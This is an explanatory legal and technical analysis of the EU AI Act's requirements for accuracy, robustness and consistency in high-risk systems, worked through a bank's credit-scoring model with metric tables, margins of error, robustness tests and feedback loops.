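The Act's drafters had an earlier text to draw on that did include reproducibility. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), from the Commission's expert group, defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements for it. One of these, technical robustness and safety, covers "reliability and reproducibility". A reliable system works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations. An AI experiment is reproducible if it shows the same behaviour when someone repeats it under the same conditions. The expert group wanted reproducibility so that scientists and policymakers could describe accurately what AI systems do.

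The Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence of February 2020 still listed reproducible outcomes among the requirements that a future law might contain. The proposal of April 2021 left them out and instead required consistent performance, as Article 15(1) now does. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models, should achieve appropriate levels of "predictability" throughout their lifecycle. The final Act does not contain that requirement.

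Other parts of the guidelines, including accuracy, human oversight and transparency, did become binding for high-risk systems. Nolte and colleagues found that the guidelines and the White Paper both treated resilience to attack as part of robustness, and that the 2021 proposal was the first official document to separate it as cybersecurity. Reliability is also still required in substance, because a system that is robust and performs consistently works properly in a range of situations.

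Consistency is a poor substitute for reproducibility. Retraining can change which applicants a model misjudges while its accuracy stays steady. A researcher who tested the March version of the bank's model might therefore learn little about which applicants the April version gets wrong.

The legislator may have had good reason to drop the word "reproducibility". A strict reproducibility rule would have been hard to reconcile with systems that keep learning, which the Act allows, and the guidelines defined the term for experiments, not for products in use. A provider or an authority cannot bring the requirement back by citing the guidelines, because Recital 27 of the Act describes the guidelines' principles as non-binding and leaves reproducibility out of its summary of technical robustness.

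### Whether recital 37 brings predictability back

The best argument that the Act does regulate predictability comes from recital 37 of the 2026 amending regulation. It says that the requirements for high-risk systems address risks inherent to AI, "including bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy", attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. The Parliament and the Council jointly adopted this description, and they listed unpredictable behaviour separately from poor robustness and accuracy, which suggests that they saw it as a distinct risk.

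*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, explains that a court may use a recital to interpret an article. But the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) it added that nobody can rely on a recital to interpret those provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording. In Recital 37, the legislator was explaining why the AI Act complements the EU's product-safety laws without duplicating them, not discussing how predictable a system has to be. The amendment did not change Articles 12 to 15.

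A law can also "address" unpredictable behaviour without prohibiting it. Testing before release reveals some of it, logs record it, and a loan officer who can override a score limits the damage. These measures are consistent with recital 37 and don't depend on any new requirement. The recital could matter more where the text has two plausible readings. If a court had to decide whether "consistently" concerns only average accuracy or also how the system treats the same person from one month to the next, recital 37 would support the second reading, though it would be only one of several arguments and not a strong one.

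### Accuracy as a functional property

Engineers have their own lists of this kind, such as the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard that catalogues the qualities a specification for an AI system might cover. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, adopted the 2023 edition without changes as *EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024). It circulated a draft of the second edition as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), with voting open until March 2026. Adoption by CEN is not enough to create a presumption that a system complies with the AI Act, because the Commission would also have to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

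The model has no entry called accuracy. Its closest equivalent is functional correctness, the degree to which a system "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision". This belongs to functional suitability, the group of qualities concerning whether the system does its job, while robustness belongs to another group, reliability. By this classification, Article 15 lists one functional property, accuracy, alongside two non-functional ones. The CEN draft describes trustworthiness as a set of non-functional requirements, so the Act's requirements for a trustworthy system are broader than trustworthiness as the draft describes it.

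The difference has no legal consequence under the Act, but it affects how the bank should organise the work. A company that leaves accuracy to its developers and "trustworthiness" to its compliance department has split Article 15 between two teams. The teams need to work together, because the standard defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its functional correctness "under any circumstances". The bank therefore has to decide how to measure accuracy before it can say how robust its system should be. Nolte and colleagues warn that the same model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another.

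The standard is useful mainly as a check on the bank's own list, and some of the matches are awkward:

- Consistency has no entry. The nearest is reliability, which arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects, describes as performing specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period. Article 15(1) supplies a period, the lifecycle, but no conditions.
- Human oversight has two. User controllability concerns whether a user can intervene in time, while intervenability concerns whether an operator can do so to prevent harm.
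- "Traceability" means something else. In the draft, it is the degree to which one can trace the results of an AI service to the needs of its users, which has little to do with logs.
- Fairness appears only as part of mitigating societal and ethical risks, among the qualities of a system in use.

The draft also includes functional adaptability, a system's ability to learn from new data or from the results of its own actions, which can work against consistency. According to CEN, more adaptability is generally better, but in some systems it can make unhelpful outcomes more likely. The draft's definition of robustness is more demanding than the Act in one respect, because it covers "any circumstances" and not only the intended purpose. However, the standard describes a scale on which systems can be placed, without requiring a particular position.

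### Counting the requirements

The properties in the table account for only part of what Articles 9 to 15 require. In September 2026, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, a group of engineers and researchers, published a count of the individual requirements in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*. They wanted to know how many concern risks specific to AI.

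The researchers split Articles 8 to 15 into their smallest numbered parts, then split those again wherever a new "shall", "must" or "may" introduced another statement, which gave 111 candidates. They removed the four in Article 8 (which only refers to the articles after it), seven permissions, six statements addressed to the Commission or other bodies, and seven that only introduced a list, leaving 87 requirements. Four raters independently classified each requirement as addressing an AI-specific risk, prescribing a process or demanding a document. Where they disagreed, a vote weighted by each rater's confidence decided the category.

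| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, logs | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, transparency | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

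Just under a third of the requirements address AI-specific risks directly. The rest concern what the provider must do and document, so an assessor could check much of the bank's compliance without running the credit-scoring model. Schnitzer and colleagues see this as typical of EU product law.

The number of requirements in an article is a poor measure of its importance. Article 15(1) contains a single "shall", so accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and consistency together count as one requirement, as does the provider's duty in Article 13 to give its name and contact details. Article 14 has 12 requirements and Article 15 has eight, largely because the legislator listed separately each thing the people overseeing a system must be able to do, but described robustness in a few general sentences.

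Two of the researchers also used the raters' notes to compile a list of 40 risk sources, which are things that can go wrong with an AI system and that the articles address at least implicitly. Of these, 17 concern data and its management, 13 concern the interaction between people and the system, and 10 concern technical weaknesses and attacks. Insufficient accuracy and lack of robustness have one entry each, whereas the attacks in Article 15(5) have several. Schnitzer and colleagues observe that the articles do not explicitly address distribution shift, although existing catalogues of AI risks usually include it. They derive insufficient accuracy, lack of robustness and vulnerability to attack from Article 15(1), but their list omits performance that varies over time, which Article 15(1) also rules out.

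The bank could use the 40 entries as a first checklist, but a risk's absence from the list does not excuse the bank from dealing with it. Article 9 requires providers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of their system, and a change in the economy is plainly foreseeable for a credit-scoring system. The study puts all 18 requirements of Article 9 in the process category. This makes the Act look more bureaucratic than it is, since those processes include tests that a system can fail.

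The division into 87 requirements follows fixed rules that others can repeat, but assigning the requirements to categories takes judgement. The raters agreed well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed least, at 0.61, about which requirements address AI-specific risks, the category that the study's main finding depends on. All four raters had backgrounds in AI engineering or research and worked at the same institution. As Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge, the raters' agreement shows that people like them can apply the categories consistently, but lawyers might apply them differently.

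The study also used the Act's original text. Three of the 40 risk sources, all about leaks or misuse of sensitive information, come from Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendment deleted when it moved those safeguards to Article 4a. Applying the same rules to the current text would yield fewer than 19 requirements in Article 10, although the bank's duties when it uses sensitive data to look for bias are much the same.

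## Choosing, measuring and declaring accuracy

Article 15(3) of the Act requires the bank to declare its credit-scoring system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act does not specify the metrics or a minimum accuracy, so the bank must choose both and be able to defend its choices.

Accuracy under the Act covers more than the share of correct predictions. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) cites the Commission's request for harmonised standards, which defines accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". This definition could include the speed or completeness of a system's answers. Schnurr suggests that providers focus on the aspects of accuracy that matter most for the system's risks. For example, speed matters more in a connected car, where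 a slow answer could cause a crash, than in a loan application, where waiting another second is safe.

The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the provider to describe its metrics, explain why they suit the system, and document its tests and test data. The provider must also give the overall expected accuracy and the "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom deployers will use the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires group results in the instructions for use only "when appropriate", so a bank that buys a scoring system may never see the group figures its supplier had to calculate.

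In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the work of assessing accuracy into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them and deciding what result to accept. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each combines a technical decision with a judgement about which errors and harms are tolerable. They expect the planned European standard on accuracy to help mainly with procedure and to leave these judgements to providers.

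### Selecting metrics

Their running example is the detection of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and they begin with an app said to be 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could score about as well by telling everyone they were healthy. The news headline they cite made a narrower claim, 99.8% accuracy "in ruling out cancer", but the objection still applies. If two moles in 1,000 were melanomas, an app that ruled out cancer every time would be right 99.8% of the time.

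The model in the bank illustration has a milder form of this problem. Suppose the bank tests it on 20,000 past loans, of which 1,000 defaulted. The model flags 2,400 loans as too risky, and 700 of these defaulted. It therefore misses 300 defaults, wrongly flags 1,700 loans that were repaid, and correctly passes the remaining 17,300.

| Metric | What it measures | Arithmetic | Model | Rule that predicts no defaults |
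|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | Correct predictions among all predictions | (700 + 17,300) / 20,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Recall | Defaulters that the model flags | 700 / 1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Precision | Flagged borrowers who default | 700 / 2,400 | 29% | Undefined |
| Specificity | Repaying borrowers that the model passes | 17,300 / 19,000 | 91.1% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | (70.0% + 91.1%) / 2 | 80.5% | 50% |

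The model's share of correct predictions is five percentage points lower than that of a rule that never identifies a defaulter. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving defaulters and repaying borrowers equal weight as groups, regardless of how many people are in each. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, recommends in its non-binding guide to accuracy that providers compare their systems with such trivial rules, but not only with them.

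A provider can easily find a flattering metric. Of the 17,600 borrowers the model passes, 17,300 repaid, so the bank could truthfully advertise that its model is "98% accurate in clearing borrowers", although passing everyone would score 95% on the same measure. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automatically checking documentation against the Act, lists an unsuitable metric first among accuracy failures. Its example is a provider that evaluates a generative system by root mean square error, a measure of how far numerical predictions fall from the true values.

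The choice should depend on the harm each error does. A missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm leads to anxiety and an unnecessary examination, so a melanoma detector needs high recall. In credit, the two errors mostly hurt different people. A missed default costs the bank money and may leave the borrower with a debt they can't repay, while a wrong flag can lead to an applicant being refused a loan. The bank therefore has a commercial reason to prefer high recall, but the Act regulates credit scoring to protect the people it can exclude, and recall doesn't measure how many people are wrongly flagged. The bank should also report that the model flags 8.9% of the borrowers who repaid, and that 71% of the people it flags would have repaid.

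### Balancing several metrics

Once the bank has several metrics, it has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose its previous scorecard flags only 700 of the same 20,000 loans, and 350 of those defaulted. It has half the new model's recall but much higher precision.

Developers often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into an F-score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

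A higher $\beta$ gives more weight to recall, and a lower one gives more weight to precision. The common F1 score uses $\beta = 1$.

| Metric | New model | Old scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 35% |
| Precision | 29% | 50% |
| Share correct | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.5% | 66.6% |
| F1 | 41% | 41% |
| F-score with $\beta = 2$ | 55% | 37% |
| F-score with $\beta = 0.5$ | 33% | 46% |

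The two systems have the same F1 score, although the old scorecard misses 650 defaulters and wrongly flags 350 borrowers, while the new model misses 300 and wrongly flags 1,700. Someone who saw only the F1 score could not tell that the new model would wrongly flag nearly five times as many good borrowers. Either system can score higher, depending on the choice of $\beta$. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that the effect of $\beta$ is non-linear, which makes it hard for an outsider to work out which priorities a score reflects.

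A more transparent method is to state how many wrong flags are as bad as one missed default. If this number is $U$, the new model does less harm than the old scorecard when

$$300U + 1{,}700 < 650U + 350,$$

which means that $U$ must be greater than about 3.9. At least the bank's managers, or an authority, can argue about that figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the method assumes the harms are comparable at all, which is controversial when one of them is a patient's death. It is less troubling for loans, but a bank that sets $U$ is still weighing its own losses against other people's access to credit.

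Credit modellers commonly use metrics that avoid the issue. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), which works through the development of a credit scorecard, uses three of them: AUROC, the Gini coefficient and average precision. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The Gini coefficient equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it gives the same information on another scale. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall.

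These metrics measure how well a model ranks borrowers, whatever cut-off the bank uses. If the bank moved the cut-off so that it refused twice as many people, the model's AUROC would not change. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing models but inadequate as the only declared figure, because the Act's requirement applies to the whole system, including the cut-off. *ComplianceAtlas* likewise treats it as a gap when acceptance thresholds cover only the model.

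The Act does not expressly require providers to report each metric separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that they should, by analogy with the separate results for groups that Annex IV requires. Point 2(b) of the annex supports their argument better than the analogy does. It requires providers to describe what the system is designed to optimise for and any trade-offs in the technical solutions they adopted to comply with the Act. A bank that chose the new model over the old scorecard made such a trade-off, and an F1 score alone would not describe it.

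### Measuring on representative data

A well-chosen metric is still misleading if the test data differ from the cases the system will meet. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires test data to have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups concerned. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires.

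Developers often add defaulters to their training data, because a model learns little from rare cases. Doing the same to the test data distorts the results. If the bank tested its model on 1,000 defaulters and 1,000 borrowers who repaid, the model would flag 700 of the defaulters and about 89 of the others. Its precision would appear to be 89% instead of 29%. Recall would stay at 70%, because it depends only on the defaulters, so checking recall alone would not reveal the problem.

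The original 20,000 loans are not fully representative either. The model will score everyone who applies, but the test leaves out the applicants the bank refused, who probably differ from those it accepted. Article 10(2) requires the provider to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. One way would be to lend to a small random sample of applicants the bank would normally refuse, though it would have to accept some losses.

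The test data must also be separate from the training data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that if a hospital has several images from one patient, it may be better to keep them all in the same set, because the system will have to work on new patients. The bank should likewise keep all of a borrower's loans in one set. In one of AESIA's examples, a system for detecting false reports, the provider uses a digital fingerprint of each text to keep the data sets apart. This catches exact copies, but the bank would need customer numbers to catch two loans to the same person. AESIA also warns against using test data to adjust a model's settings, because this inflates the results.

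Even with perfectly representative data, chance affects the result. For recall, the approximate margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of defaulters in the test. With 1,000 defaulters and a recall of 70%, the margin is about 2.8 percentage points either way. The other 19,000 loans do nothing to reduce it, so a test that looks very large gives only a moderately precise figure for recall.

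The margin is much wider for small groups. If only 100 of the defaulters were self-employed, and the model flagged 70 of them, the margin for their recall would be about 9 points, from 61% to 79%. The test could therefore miss that recall is several points worse for the self-employed than for everyone else. To reduce the margin to 2.8 points, the bank would need 1,000 self-employed defaulters, or about 20,000 loans to self-employed people if 5% default.

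Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can have the right proportions of each sex and each ethnic group and still be unreliable for a combined group such as black women. If the bank had 20 defaulters who were both self-employed and under 30, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. Annex IV requires the degrees of accuracy for groups but does not mention margins of error. AESIA recommends documenting these margins, because the figures for small groups would be close to meaningless without them.

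The bank may need to use sensitive data, under the exception in Article 4a, to find out who belongs to some groups. According to Recital 9 of the EU's 2026 amendment, this exception applies early to give providers time to prepare, so the bank does not have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

Because the margin of error of an F-score has no simple formula, developers usually estimate it by bootstrapping. They draw many new test sets at random from the existing one and observe how much the score varies. Neither bootstrapping nor the formula for recall can correct for the missing applicants, because both assume that the test data resemble the cases the system will handle. *ComplianceAtlas* treats evaluation done only offline or in a laboratory as a gap for systems such as credit scorers. That is stricter than Article 9(7), which permits testing in real-world conditions without requiring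 it.

None of these figures measures how reliable the score is for a particular applicant. Schnurr recommends that systems report the uncertainty of each output. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose training several models of similar overall accuracy and measuring how often they disagree about the same person. If half of those models would refuse an applicant, the applicant has reason to doubt the decision, even if all of the models have a recall of 70%.

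### Setting the threshold

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the bank to set its threshold before the test. *ComplianceAtlas* rightly rejects purely relative thresholds, such as "better than baseline", since a poor model can beat a worse one. The bank can still base its threshold on a comparison if it measures the alternative first and writes down a number.

The bank also has to decide in advance how to treat the margin of error. Suppose it requires a recall of at least 68%, and the model's measured recall is 70%, with a margin of error that extends down to 67.2%. The model passes if only the measured figure has to meet the threshold, but fails if the whole range has to be above it. Article 9 calls for "probabilistic thresholds", which may suggest the stricter method but could simply mean thresholds for rates such as recall.

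Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues regard the threshold as the choice that most obviously depends on values, because it determines how much harm is tolerable. A provider could take this to mean that any threshold is as good as any other if the documentation gives reasons for it.

Schnurr narrows the range by reading the Act's "generally acknowledged state of the art" as the alternatives commonly available for the same task. On this reading, a system should be at least as accurate as the average human who does the task, or as a commonly used conventional technical system if that is more accurate. Other AI systems count too, but only if their accuracy is well established and not exceptional, because otherwise one outstanding product could immediately make all its competitors unlawful. Schnurr would allow a provider to fall below the benchmark if it proved that the system's other benefits outweighed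 the risks.

Schnurr also proposes that regulators treat compliance with this principle as creating a presumption of conformity. The Act itself gives providers no such presumption for matching the average human. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a project that Amazon, Microsoft, two national regulators and others supported. The paper's benchmark is fairly lenient towards providers, but it follows the Act's wording more closely than a demand for the best available accuracy would.

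Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise several difficulties with comparing a system to human performance. People differ in skill, so the provider has to choose whether to compare the system with the average person or the best. A system might also beat people on one metric and lose on another. The accuracy it needs depends on its role as well. An app that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, but lower accuracy could be acceptable in one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. Similarly, a credit score that only prompts a loan officer to look more closely may need less precision than one that leads directly to refusal.

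In the credit example, neither of the bank's systems, as configured, is better at everything, so comparing them doesn't show whether the new model is accurate enough. But suppose the bank adjusts the new model's cut-off until it flags 700 loans, as the old scorecard does, and finds that 400 of these defaulted. The new model now misses fewer defaulters and wrongly flags fewer good borrowers than the old scorecard. The bank can conclude, without weighing one harm against the other, that the new model is better at separating the two groups. If the old scorecard had done better on both counts, the new model would be hard to defend as state of the art.

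To choose the cut-off, someone still has to judge whether catching more defaulters justifies wrongly flagging more people who would have repaid. Moving from 700 flags to 2,400 catches 300 more defaulters but wrongly flags 1,400 more people, almost five for each additional defaulter.

The risk assessment under Article 9 restricts that decision further. The provider has to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The bank therefore cannot defend the extra 1,400 wrong flags merely by pointing to its profits. It could argue that the system's purpose is to identify people who won't repay, and that lending to them can harm them too. But Article 9(5) requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Value choices are therefore unavoidable, but they concern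 the balance between errors more than the quality of the model. A bank that ignored better established methods could not justify that by appealing to its values.

Comparison is weakest where nobody knows the right answers. For instance, the bank can't easily measure how accurate its loan officers were, because the applicants they refused left no repayment records. For such cases, Schnurr suggests requiring accuracy "sufficient to avoid causing risks" to the intended users or a subgroup of them. If this requirement protected applicants, and authorities took it literally, no credit scorer would pass, because every one refuses some people who would have repaid.

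### Declaring the level

Under Article 13, the instructions must state the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and validated "and which can be expected", as well as any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The information must be complete, correct and clear. Recital 74 also urges providers to avoid misleading statements. It would be true to describe the bank's model as "90% accurate", but most readers would assume from this that the model was better than doing nothing.

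A more useful declaration would state the cut-off, describe the test data, and disclose that the data exclude applicants the bank refused. It would give the recall as 70%, plus or minus 2.8 points, and the precision as 29%, plus or minus 1.8 points. It would add that the model flags 8.9% of the borrowers who repay, and give the results for groups such as the self-employed with their wider margins of error. If a software company sold the system to other banks, it would also have to warn them that precision depends on how common defaults are among their customers.

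It is unclear whether the declared level is a forecast or a guarantee. AESIA refers to metrics "guaranteed by the provider" and to minimum levels, and expects the system to alert a human when it can't meet them. If the level is a guarantee, a cautious bank would declare a recall of 67%, near the bottom of the margin of error. Article 13 refers only to the level that "can be expected", for which 70% is the better estimate. Until an authority or a court decides, the bank can declare the estimate with its margin of error.

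## Testing robustness and dealing with feedback loops

The bank's declared recall of 70% comes from a test in which every application was complete and correct. In use, clerks mistype figures, the credit register goes offline and applicants leave fields blank. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to withstand such problems. It also covers systems whose decisions shape the data they later learn from.

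### What Article 15(4) requires

Some papers misquote or misnumber the paragraph's four sentences, so the European Commission's official text is the safest starting point. The first sentence requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" and specifically mentions errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, so the bank can't dismiss a typing error or a broken register feed as somebody else's mistake. The second requires "technical and organisational measures", which could include a technical check that rejects impossible ages and an organisational rule about whom to call when the register fails.

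The Act allows but does not require providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans". A backup keeps the system working, for instance by querying a second credit register, whereas a fail-safe plan stops it safely. *Recital 75* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial website about the Act, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that interrupt the system's operation when certain anomalies occur or when it leaves predetermined boundaries. Nolte and colleagues quote the phrase as "back-up or contingency plans", which loses this meaning because a contingency plan could be just a written document.

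The last sentence concerns feedback loops, and only in systems that "continue to learn" after release.

### How resilient a system has to be

Nolte and colleagues interpret an "appropriate" level of robustness as the highest possible level. They use Articles 8 and 9 to determine that level, and those articles provide grounds for both a higher and a lower one.

Some provisions of the AI Act limit what providers must do. *Article 8*, as published by the European Commission, refers only to the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9, in the Commission's consolidated text, allows a balance between requirements and covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information.

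Article 9(5) supports the stricter reading because it requires both that risk be reduced "in as far as technically feasible" and that the remaining risk be acceptable. The bank therefore can't stop as soon as the remaining risk is acceptable. If a day's programming would let the system catch incomes entered in the wrong currency without harming anything else, the bank would have to make the change. If the standard were only "appropriate", the bank could argue that the system was already good enough.

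Neither article mentions cost. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, draws on the "reasonably practicable" approach in safety regulation and argues for adjusting controls to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. Under this approach in British safety law, a company may omit a precaution if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Some limit on cost seems necessary, since otherwise a provider would have to keep paying for ever smaller improvements, but "technically feasible" does not obviously set one.

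Nolte and colleagues' reading therefore holds in a weaker form, in which the system must be as robust as acknowledged methods allow without upsetting the balance with the other requirements.

### Choosing what to test

No test can show that a system is robust to everything. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, separate the "robustness of what" from the "robustness to what". Their approach comes down to five steps:

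1. Choose the aspect of performance that must stay stable, and a metric for it.
2. Choose the disturbances that the system must withstand in the setting where people will use it.
3. Measure the metric on undisturbed data.
4. Introduce a disturbance and measure again.
5. Compare the fall with a tolerance, which should be smaller where the risks are higher.

If $M_0$ is the undisturbed result, $M_d$ the disturbed one and $\tau$ the tolerance, the system passes when

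$$M_0 - M_d \le \tau.$$

Tamponi and colleagues derive the tolerance from the context of use. The provider has to set the tolerance before the test, as with an accuracy threshold.

The relevant disturbances depend on the use case, the data and the model. An online loan form probably produces more blank fields than a branch where a clerk asks every question. Tables of figures can have missing values or wrong units, images can be noisy or blurred, and text can contain typing errors. Some types of model accept a blank field, while others need separate code to fill it, which the bank also has to test.

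Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers to show how much the tests can differ. Both studies used the same general kind of neural network and measured AUROC before and after the disturbance. In one, researchers exposed a classifier that detected kidney cancer in tissue images to six kinds of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths, and also recorded how often the manipulation succeeded. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. They tested it on more images from that hospital and on an American collection that included other lung abnormalities.

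A good result in one test would be weak evidence of a good result in the other. The studies cover what their researchers wanted to investigate, which is not everything a buyer would need to know. For example, a hospital that bought the kidney classifier would still want to see how well it worked on another laboratory's slides. The Act would also place the two tests under different requirements, robustness for a change of hospital and cybersecurity for deliberate manipulation.

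Unlike Article 15(4), the cybersecurity rules in Article 15(5) do not mention organisational measures, and Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must take them anyway. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77*, a company that relies on the Cyber Resilience Act to be deemed compliant with these rules should also consider AI-specific vulnerabilities and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights in its risk assessment under that law. The recital's opening words confirm that this route does not cover robustness or accuracy.

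Like retraining, a disturbance can change individual answers while average performance stays the same. AESIA's *Robustness guideline* (2025) describes a test that could detect this, using the example of a police system that sorts crime reports into true and false. The provider takes equal numbers of each, changes 5% of the words at random and studies how sensitive the system is to the changes. AESIA is most concerned about true reports that the system marks as false, because the police might then not handle them properly. The bank could similarly change one digit of each applicant's postcode and count the decisions that change.

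### A missing income field

Suppose the bank expects a partial failure of the credit register to leave the income field blank for a tenth of applicants. It deletes the income from a random tenth of its 20,000 test loans and runs the model again. The model now flags 640 of the 1,000 defaulters instead of 700, and it still wrongly flags 1,700 borrowers who repaid.

| Metric | Complete data | Income missing for a tenth | Fall in points |
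|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 64% | 6 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.5% | 77.5% | 3 |
| Precision | 29% | 27% | 2 |
| Share correct | 90.0% | 89.7% | 0.3 |

With a tolerance of four percentage points, the model would fail on recall and pass on the other three metrics. The share correct is a particularly poor metric here. Even if the model missed every defaulter, its share correct would fall by only 3.5 points, to 86.5%, and it would still pass.

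The overall recall also understates the problem. About 100 of the defaulters lost their income data. If the model still flags 70% of the other 900, it catches 630 of them, which leaves only 10 of the 100. For people with no income on file, recall has dropped from 70% to 10%. If $q$ is the share of defaulters whose income is missing, overall recall is

$$0.70(1-q) + 0.10q = 0.70 - 0.60q.$$

The bank chose $q$ itself. If it had deleted the income from 1% of the loans, recall would have fallen by only 0.6 points and the model would have passed. In an outage that removed the income from every loan, the model would catch one defaulter in ten. A useful test report therefore justifies the assumed size of the disturbance and gives separate results for the people affected.

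The bank was right to use the same loans for both runs. If the model flagged no defaulter in the second run that it had missed in the first, the fall in recall is 6 points, plus or minus about 1.5, which is clearly above the tolerance. With two separate samples of 1,000 defaulters, the margin would have been about 4 points, and the true fall could have been from 2 to 10 points.

### Falling back on people

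The simplest remedy is for the system to detect the blank field and request a payslip from the applicant. If that is impossible, it could withhold the score and send the application to a loan officer. Recall on the 18,000 applications the model still scores would return to 70%, but the bank would have to count the officers' decisions too.

| Who decides on the 2,000 incomplete applications | Defaulters caught overall | Recall | Good borrowers wrongly flagged or refused |
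|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 640 | 64% | 1,700 |
| Officers who catch half the defaulters and wrongly refuse as many people as the model would | 680 | 68% | 1,700 |
| Officers who refuse everyone | 730 | 73% | 3,430 |

To keep overall recall within the tolerance, the officers have to catch at least 30 of the 100 defaulters in their files. Refusing everyone would raise recall above its original level, but it would also double the number of good borrowers turned away. The bank therefore also needs a limit on wrong refusals, or a bad fallback could count as an improvement.

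AESIA's guide gives the comparable example of a system that ranks employees for promotion and might disadvantage those with incomplete records. The system alerts staff when an employee's record contains less information than average, so that someone can fill the gaps. It also produces an alternative ranking, using data from employees with complete records to estimate what is missing. The estimates allow the process to continue, but they could make an unusual employee look typical.

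AESIA also recommends that a system shut down automatically if nobody answers an alert within a safe time. Shutting down a credit scorer prevents wrong scores, but it may leave someone who urgently needs a loan without an answer.

Redundancy helps only if the backup does not share the fault. In AESIA's police example, the provider runs the system in several data centres so officers can still use it if one centre fails. Copies of the bank's model in different cities would keep it available too, but each would receive the same incomplete application and make the same mistake. To handle missing incomes, the bank needs a second source of data.

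### Feedback loops and systems that keep learning

The bank's own decisions can also distort its data. If a system continues to learn, the last sentence of Article 15(4) requires its provider to develop it in a way that eliminates or reduces "as far as possible" the risk of possibly biased outputs influencing later inputs. The provider must also address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) contrasts this duty, which concerns a system's outputs, with Article 10, which concerns the data that go into it.

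Suppose that 5% of borrowers in each of two groups default. A bank's model estimates the risk correctly for the first group but puts it at 8% for the second, because the bank's 1,000 past loans to that group date from a recession and 80 of them defaulted. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 7%, so it stops lending to the second group and gets no new repayment records from it. Retraining the model therefore produces the same 8% estimate each time.

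The feedback loop preserves only errors that lead the bank to refuse loans. If the model's estimate of the group's risk were too low, at 3%, the bank would lend, see 5% of the borrowers default and correct the estimate.

Lending to a random sample of people it would otherwise refuse, which would fill gaps in the bank's test data, could also break the loop. If the bank makes $n$ such loans, 5% of them default and it pools the results with the old records, the estimate drops below the cut-off when

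$$\frac{80 + 0.05n}{1{,}000 + n} < 0.07,$$

which means that $n$ must be greater than 500. About 25 of those borrowers would default. Giving the recession loans less weight would reduce the number needed. The bank may prefer not to bear these losses, but it would struggle to argue that doing nothing reduces the risk "as far as possible".

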